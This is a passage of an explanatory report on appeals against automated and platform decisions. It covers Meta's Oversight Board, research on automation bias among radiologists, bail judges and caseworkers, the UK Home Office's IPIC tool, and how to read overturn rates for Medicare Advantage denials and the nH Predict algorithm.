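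Users who win after a proper review can't rely on platforms to carry out the decision either. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups had reported, mostly for hate speech, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, it reviewed 20 racist Instagram posts and decided that Meta should have removed all of them, but several stayed online. Platforms don't consistently report what they do with the centre's rulings, so outsiders can't calculate how often they carry them out.

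Regulators can put some pressure on platforms to carry out settlement bodies' decisions. Article 35 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and the Council of the European Union's text lists carrying out these decisions as one way to do this. That doesn't make any single decision binding, but a platform that ignored hundreds of rulings on hate speech might find it harder to persuade the European Commission that it was managing the risk. In 2026, platforms, settlement bodies and regulators discussed common standards, which could deal with missing content.

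### How the Oversight Board chooses and decides cases

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, began taking cases in 2020. A user must first exhaust Meta's own appeals and apply within 15 days of doing so. Board members choose a small number of cases, preferring those that are difficult, affect many people or raise a question about Meta's policies. Meta can also refer cases. A panel questions Meta, considers public comments, and decides whether Meta followed its own rules and its human rights responsibilities.

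The photographer would have had little chance of being chosen. The rule on blurred nipples is clear and Meta seems to have misapplied it, so the case is easy to decide but a poor test case, unless the same fault turned out to have removed thousands of other photos.

Under the Board's charter, its ruling on a post binds Meta. Meta has seven days to restore the post or take it down, unless doing so would break the law. It should do the same with identical posts in the same context, if that is technically and operationally feasible. The Board can also recommend wider changes, such as a clearer rule or a better appeal form. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly to a recommendation, but it can reject it.

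Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The appendix in which Meta tracks its progress has 89 entries for the second half of that year, some of which combine similar recommendations. Meta marked 21 complete, 49 in progress and 17 long term, and said it would give no further updates on the other two.

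Meta had chosen to implement only in part at least six of the eight transparency recommendations it marked complete. In one, the Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older tool for tracking posts, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. As proof, the Board wanted a list of those researchers and how long each had waited. Meta built a new application portal, refused to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation complete.

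### The Colombian police cartoon

The Board's 2022 decision on a cartoon from Colombia best illustrates why a ruling on one post may not be enough. In September 2020, a Facebook user posted the cartoon, which was based on the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person lying on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because someone had wrongly added the image to one of its matching banks.

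A matching bank stores a digital fingerprint of each forbidden image. When someone uploads a picture, the software calculates its fingerprint and looks for the same one in the bank. This saves people from judging the same terrorist video thousands of times. It also means that one person's mistake applies to every copy of the image, including copies posted years earlier.

The Board found that 215 people had appealed against the removal of the cartoon and 98% of them had won. Meta's reviewers had therefore decided about 211 times that the image was acceptable, but each successful appeal restored only one post. The image stayed in the bank, and the software kept removing new copies. Meta removed it from the bank only after the case reached the Board. The user who brought the case had lost their own appeal to Meta.

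Meta could have noticed the mistake much earlier. Suppose an image does break the rules and reviewers wrongly restore such images 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the first five appeals all succeed is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Five wins in a row would therefore have been strong evidence that the image didn't belong in the bank. Reviewers can share the same misunderstanding, so it would be safer to review the image again after five wins than to delete it from the bank automatically. The extra review would have taken very little work.

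The Board similarly recommended that Meta reassess banked images when many people appeal and many of them win, and that it publish error rates for its banks. The appeals worked, but nobody used their results to trigger an override. Arkansas officials had the same choice when they discussed whether to compensate people who had not appealed.

### The account-ban decision

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), its first decision on a permanent account ban, concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. He had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face and had called her a "whore" in another post.

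Meta reviewed these posts together only after the journalist complained to people she knew at the company. Her contacts had to raise the complaint with internal teams twice. Meta removed only the insult the first time, but the second time it recognised the bullseyes as threats and banned the account permanently. The Board agreed with the ban but was seriously concerned that someone without her connections would have had "no recourse".

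Her experience shows that a failure to act can do as much harm as a wrongful removal. It also shows that an informal override can make a system look better than it is, because Meta eventually reached the right answer through a route that almost nobody else could use. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, also needed an informal override, but for a removal. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Constantin reports that she sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

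The Oversight Board also criticised the penalties. Instagram had blocked the user from broadcasting live on ten occasions, although his offending posts were not live broadcasts. Instagram had no temporary suspension to use before a permanent ban. Meta's published rules were also inconsistent, with one page listing a 30-day limit on posting after five violations and another listing it after ten.

The decision set out five principles for Meta and other platforms:

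- publish clear and complete rules on what leads to a permanent ban
- tell banned users the detailed reasons, including whether automation or a government request played a part
- share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence
- offer fair appeals, in which users can explain themselves in writing and people review the borderline cases
- publish detailed figures on bans

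The Board warned against expecting a different result from an appeal that repeats the same automated process. If the model and its input haven't changed, it will usually repeat its mistake, so appeals would correct almost none of the errors, however many people appealed. A written explanation helps because it changes the input. Rodney could have written that hackers controlled her account when the material appeared, and even an automated reviewer could then have checked the login records. A human reviewer is still useful when the explanation depends on something the system doesn't record.

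More than 750 people sent suitable comments on the case. Many said that Meta had banned them for reasons they didn't understand, or had rejected their appeals within moments. These accounts are anecdotal, and some of the people may have deserved their bans. But the case did little to test their complaints, because Meta chose to refer it and the threats were so serious that the ban was easy to defend. A mistaken ban for child exploitation, with an instant refusal on appeal, would have been a much harder test of Meta's process.

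The case was a pilot, so the principles are not even formal recommendations, and Meta has no duty to respond to them. The Board's charter also doesn't let banned users bring such cases themselves, so unless that changes, the Board can review a ban only if Meta asks.

### Can a board that hears so few cases matter?

The three levels have almost opposite strengths:

| | Meta's own appeal | Out-of-court body | Oversight Board |
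|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Most users | EU users, for disputes the body covers | A few chosen cases; no user appeals over bans |
| Speed | Moments to weeks | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | Often many months |
| Independence | None | Certified by a national regulator | Separate from Meta, but Meta funds it |
| Force | Meta carries out its own decision | Not binding | Binding for the post, not for wider changes |

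Critics say the Board hears too few cases to matter. It is clearly too small to be an effective way of correcting individual mistakes. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions, or roughly one for every 108,000 appeals. Even multiplying its staff by ten would make almost no difference to the average user's chance of getting a decision.

The better argument for the Board is that one decision can expose a fault that affects many people. If Meta wrongly removed a million posts a year and a recommendation prevented 1% of those mistakes, it would save 10,000 posts, far more than the Board could review. The cartoon case is evidence that this can happen, since Meta had about 211 signals that its bank was wrong but acted only when the Board took the case. Turner also reports that after the Board's guidance, Meta improved the notices it sends when it removes posts at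 a government's request, and the share of users it notified rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

But these wider benefits depend on the part of the Board's work that doesn't bind Meta. Meta must restore a cartoon if the Board tells it to, but it can decline to change how it checks its banks. A court or appeal tribunal can have a large effect with few cases because its rulings govern later ones. The Board's influence depends more on publicity and on Meta's willingness to listen. Outsiders can't easily measure that influence when Meta marks its own partial changes as complete.

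The Board is least useful to people who have lost an account, because they can't appeal to it. A settlement body will rarely see the content it needs, so Meta's own review is usually the only one that gets an account back. In the EU, people can also sue at any stage, and a court can issue an order that Meta must obey. Suing would rarely be worth the cost for one missing photo, but it might be for a couple whose business depends on nearly a million followers.

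## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing that software is wrong. EU law gives some people a right to human intervention, Colorado will require reviewers not to default to the system's output, and the American Arbitration Association has a human check its AI's draft awards. Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong output or by changing a right one. Fixing the first problem may worsen the second, because reviewers who become more suspicious of the software will probably reject more of its correct outputs too.

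Researchers have measured both failures. Most of their studies involve people such as radiologists and bail judges, who use a machine's advice to make a first decision, rather than people who hear appeals.

### Accepting wrong output

Radiology suits this kind of experiment because researchers often know the right answer. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns of figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The last column combines them for the 40 later images.

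| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

A radiologist in the experiment who copied every AI suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The less experienced groups did worse, and the most experienced group did barely better. The radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected nearly one in five of the right ones.

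The gap between the first two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice. Right suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so the inexperienced ones would probably have scored below 79.7% alone. If they would have scored 55%, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 35 percentage points, not 60. The simulated product was also wrong on 30% of the later images, a high error rate for a tool that a hospital would buy.

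*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* offers a better comparison, because nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Experience helped here too, though the sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group supplied only 30 of these ratings.

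Language models might make the problem worse, since they can give a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but identified no study that tested it directly. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw a language model's risk estimate with an explicit interpretation, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers counted any answer that matched a wrong suggestion as automation bias. A match alone doesn't prove that the advice caused the mistake, because some residents would have made the same mistake unaided. A study of caseworkers or moderators would have the same problem, so it would need to measure how often people get the same cases wrong without the machine.

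Outside medicine, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* tested whether people would resist a discriminatory AI. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They asked each to pick one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Recruiters earned more if they picked someone who had added well, and bankers earned more if they picked someone who had repaid a lot.

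About a third of the professionals chose without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI had produced their grades, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

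Yet the professionals did not trust either AI blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the advice so weakly that they earned no more than people who received none, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias. Advice that people mostly ignore can still skew the results. If it shifts 5 in every 100 choices from a woman to a man, 5,000 women lose a job or loan in 100,000 decisions.

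The participants also had a financial reason to go along with the unfair grades. Their pay depended on performance, which the generic models predicted more accurately than the fair ones in the researchers' own checks (about 92% against 85%). Real employers create similar pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

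### Changing right output

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, an algorithm scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or face arrest for a new crime, and recommends release or detention. The judge can reject the recommendation for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

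It is hard to tell whether an override was a good idea. A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests, which the researchers call misconduct, simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

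That comparison is also difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers compared outcomes under lenient and strict judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant in a given risk group were released.

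They found that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. In 10,000 releases, that would mean about 240 more defendants who miss court or are arrested again. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing whom to release at random.

The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics and years of experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In the researchers' survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

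The less skilled judges also made specific mistakes. They put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone out on bail was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. They also set cash bail more often, which can make release depend on a defendant's money rather than risk.

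The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify who belonged in the 10%, so the city could not use them to choose which judges may override the algorithm. The comparison also counts only misconduct, which is reasonable for bail in that city, where the law requires judges to consider nothing else. But many officials have wider aims, and some decisions, such as how many hours of home care to provide, have no later outcome to check them against.

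### Reviewers who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether trained staff notice wrong scores in real cases. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or that someone would report the family again. If the risk of removal was in the highest band, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. But the software misread some inputs as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

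De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch. For the later reports, they compared the score that staff saw with the score the tool should have shown. When staff saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports if the score was too low, but only about 30% if it was right or too high. Reports that should have scored in the highest band were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

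The staff's suspicion also had a basis. In that middle range, the county provided services to the family after more than half of the investigations of underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports the tool placed in the highest band, and 57% of those it placed there by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, since the corrected score was also only a prediction. But the gap of nine percentage points is much smaller than the gap for scores that were too low, perhaps because staff had to persuade a supervisor before skipping an investigation.

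De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons why the staff did well. The staff still had the phone call and the county's records, so they could read the family history that the software had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who had always worked with a score might not do as well.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance, which the researchers described as 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Some participants believed an algorithm had produced the scores, and others believed consultants had.

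In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% of those who saw an algorithm's scores dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those who saw the consultants' scores. Most people in both groups followed the written evaluation instead. A second experiment, with 904 people, had similar results. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants.

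The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second, 8.6% of participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when she had a typical Dutch surname, and 12.3% did so when she had a Moroccan one. This gap is fairly weak evidence of selective adherence, because one of that size in either direction would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The gap was no greater when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from a consultant.

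The civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. However, selective adherence has some support from real courts. The same paper describes research on Kentucky judges, who were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one.

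The Dutch study and the mammogram experiment involved very different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The school board members had the contrary evidence in plain words next to the score, while an inexperienced radiologist had to find it in an X-ray. A reviewer who reads a doctor's letter saying that a claimant cannot stand has a task more like the school board members'. One who must work out whether a formula has coded cerebral palsy correctly has a task more like the radiologist's, or a harder one.

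### When does adding a person help?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

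Combining people with the AI improved on both when the people were better, but lowered performance when the AI was better. One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%. But they judged only about 55% of possibly fake hotel reviews correctly, and with the AI they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

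The bail study fits this pattern, as does the earlier calculation in which review became harmful as the machine improved. But the pattern applies only to the task the researchers measured. An AI might predict missed appointments better than any official and still have no information about the bus strike that caused one.

Neither explanations of the AI's output nor information about its confidence significantly affected how well combinations of humans and AI performed. This weakens the case for relying on explanations to turn passive officials into good reviewers. It is much weaker evidence about the explanations that EU law requires organisations to give to the person affected, because that person can compare them with the facts of their own life.

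### What helps a reviewer notice a mistake?

Reviewers who improved on a machine usually had relevant information that it lacked. Hotline staff had information from the phone call, and the best bail judges considered a defendant's health and finances. Extra information isn't enough by itself, because the less skilled judges had the same kinds of reports and used them badly.

Independent judgements are valuable partly because people and machines make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. A doctor who reads the AI's answer before forming a view may repeat its error, which reduces this benefit. It might therefore help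 to have reviewers read the file before they see the machine's determination.

Expertise helped radiologists a lot, but years of experience did not separate good bail judges from bad ones. Feedback could explain the difference, because a radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy whether a patient had cancer, while a judge who detains a harmless defendant never learns that the defendant was harmless. Twenty years in the job may therefore teach a judge little about that kind of mistake. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study also complained that they could not find out whether they or the AI had been right.

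Practice with a tool may not be enough for people to catch its mistakes either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people used an algorithm over several rounds and were told how it worked, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

The evidence on time is less direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on software. Most bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report omitted.

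Reviewers may also face consequences for disagreeing with the machine. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can defend herself more easily if the algorithm agreed with her.

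Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often may have protected the judges from criticism but did little to improve their decisions.

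### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to suggest what officials should do next in a migrant's case. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year trying to get documents about it under freedom of information law. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain.

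The documents also indicate that officials must give a reason when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this design, together with targets and a backlog of cases, encourages officials to approve whatever the tool suggests.

Time pressure might lead officials to accept recommendations they think are wrong. Suppose an official needs six minutes to check a case properly and another six to write a reason if she rejects the machine's recommendation. If her manager expects 60 cases in a seven-hour day, checking them takes six hours. That leaves her time to reject only ten recommendations, even if she thinks 15 are wrong. She could reject the other five by checking some files less carefully, but then she would miss other mistakes.

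The Home Office disputes that IPIC makes decisions. In a statement quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, it said the tool only makes recommendations, which staff can accept or reject, and that there are no targets for either. It also said the tool follows business rules and involves no training. Having no target for acceptances is a safeguard, but a target for total cases could create the same pressure to accept recommendations.

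Asking officials why they reject a recommendation can reveal faults in the tool. But requiring reasons only for rejections makes it easier to agree, and leaves no record of why an official accepted a bad recommendation, which is what a migrant's lawyer would most want to see. This design doesn't prove that officials approve mistakes. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to ignore the highest scores, and they still chose not to investigate a third of those reports. To find out whether officials approve IPIC's mistakes, someone would have to check a sample of accepted recommendations against the files.

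Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the ICO on 18 August 2025, challenges how the Home Office processes migrants' personal data through IPIC and a second tool, used for electronic monitoring.

### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies algorithms in government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules let a government adopt a faulty tool on the false assurance that an official will catch its mistakes, and let both the agency and its vendor avoid responsibility when the tool goes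 wrong.

A welfare agency might want to buy software that would accuse 1,000 honest people of fraud each year. Legislators would probably refuse to let the software stop payments by itself, but they might agree if an official had to approve each accusation. If the officials caught 20% of the mistakes, roughly what the inexperienced radiologists managed, the agency would still wrongly accuse 800 people. Without the promise of human review, the agency might have accused none of them, because legislators would have rejected the software. With human review, the agency could also blame an official for each mistake.

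Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

One reply is that human oversight sometimes works, as it did at the child welfare hotline. The Parliament Magazine article makes this point and argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In practice this is close to Green's own demand for evidence. The main difference is that Green would also ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all, which can't be settled by testing the reviewers.

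Another reply is that a weak check may still be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings give this only limited support. The state's unemployment agency later reversed a smaller share of the findings that involved staff than of those that didn't, but still far too many for staff to count as a reliable safeguard.

Review can also be worth having even when it doesn't improve accuracy because, as Kaminski and Urban argue, letting people respond respects their dignity. This argument supports a real hearing, but it gives little support to having an official sign a list of results without ever meeting the claimants, the kind of oversight Green criticises most convincingly.

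### From first decisions to appeals

An appeal reviewer has some advantages over the people in these studies. The reviewer hears from someone who thinks the result is wrong and may bring evidence the system never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. Such evidence resembles the phone call that helped the hotline staff. Because people with a wrong result are more likely to appeal, a change on appeal is also more likely to be a correction.

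Other differences could make an appeal reviewer more deferential than a bail judge. A bail judge must decide every case, but a binding determination stands if the reviewer does nothing. An internal reviewer may also not want to embarrass the agency or a colleague who may have already approved the result. An independent tribunal member should feel less of this pressure.

We therefore can't conclude from the mammogram experiment that tribunals catch only a fifth of wrong decisions, or from the bail study that 90% of tribunal members do more harm than good. The reasons why reviewers succeed or fail are more likely to apply to tribunals than the percentages are. For example, a hearing officer in Idaho who could not understand the budget formula had the same problem as an inexperienced radiologist, but worse.

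A tribunal could study its own members directly by giving two groups of them the same files from closed cases in which the right result is now clear, and showing the machine's output to only one group. If the members who saw the output missed more of its errors, that would be good evidence of automation bias in appeals. The cases the machine got right would show how often members overturn a correct decision.

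## What do appeal and overturn rates show?

Agencies, insurers and platforms seldom test their reviewers like this. They more often publish an overturn rate, the share of reviewed determinations that the reviewer changes. The rate covers only contested decisions, though people tend to read it as a measure of how often the original decisions were wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests for treatment, and 1,000 of those denials are wrong. A quarter of the people wrongly denied appeal, and so do 5% of those rightly denied. Reviewers see 250 wrong denials and 450 right ones. They reverse 225 of the wrong denials (90%) and 45 of the right ones (10%).

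The overturn rate is about 39% (270 of 700 appeals), although only 10% of the denials were wrong. After the appeals, 775 wrong denials still stand, 750 because nobody appealed them and 25 because the reviewer made a mistake.

The same overturn rate can come from a much better or much worse insurer. In each row below, the reviewers are exactly as good as in the first example:

| Wrong denials in 10,000 | Appeals by people wrongly denied | Appeals by people rightly denied | Overturn rate | Wrong denials left standing |
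|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 180 | 39% | 110 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 450 | 39% | 775 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 540 | 39% | 2,730 |

New evidence also makes overturn rates harder to interpret. If a doctor forgets to attach a test result, the insurer may be right to refuse a scan based on the file it has, and right to approve it when the result arrives with the appeal. A clearer request form might have spared the patient the wait, but a more accurate algorithm would not have.

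### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a part of the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

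That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, and about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every other denial was right, about 9% of the denials were wrong. If all the unappealed denials were wrong too, the figure would be 98%. Appeal statistics alone can't narrow this range.

A random sample of decisions can show how often they are wrong, including those nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, sampled denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Experts in Medicare's rules, and doctors where necessary, checked the files of 247 prior authorization denials and estimated that 13% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's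 coverage rules. In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such rule, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

The Inspector General estimated that only 3% of the cases were wrong denials that insurers reversed within three months, which left about ten in every 13 wrong denials in place. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that someone appealed.

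These figures also suggest that many reversals did not correct an obvious mistake. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials, about twice the Inspector General's 3%. New evidence could explain the difference. But the 3% is based on a handful of cases, and the two sources cover different periods and insurers.

The 13% figure is uncertain too. A simple random sample of 247 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the margin here is probably wider because the Inspector General sampled some insurers more heavily than others. The Inspector General also couldn't tell whether the Medicare agency would have allowed some of the insurers' extra criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. Still, the 13% figure is far better evidence about wrong denials than any overturn rate.

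An agency could use the same method for its own determinations. In the worked example, about 81 of a random sample of 1,000 uncontested denials would be wrong, as would 36% of a separate sample of appealed denials. Weighting each result by the number of denials in its group would give the true error rate of 10%. The reviewers should be independent of the agency and shouldn't know which cases were appealed. They should also sample approvals, because people rarely appeal mistakes in their favour.

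### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a class action over nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). In 2023 naviHealth wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and those who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

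Social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, traces this to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. That is good evidence of 18 mistakes, but nobody has checked the other 9,980 cases. The true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%, and the few families who appeal probably have stronger cases than average.

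nH Predict's error rate could be as high as 90%. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed about 85% of its computer's fraud findings when it reviewed them without waiting for people to appeal. A similar review of nH Predict could test the 90% claim.

Newer evidence covers naviHealth, though not the algorithm itself. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% of the requests insurers handled themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. These decisions concerned whether nursing care should start, while Lokken's case is about when it should end.

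The lawsuit may not depend on the error rate. In February 2025, a federal judge let the plaintiffs pursue breach-of-contract claims (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of the claims review it had promised. On that theory, members could have lost money even if the algorithm's predictions were accurate.

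The plaintiffs won access to a wide range of internal documents in March 2026, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Hospital Review. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other members or whether nH Predict led to wrongful denials.

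### Who doesn't appeal?

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, as happened to some of the Michigan workers. Others know about the decision but are too ill to fight it. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver said, "Appealing an insurance issue is taxing on a good day." She added that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard, and that relatives may have to learn an unfamiliar system during a family crisis.

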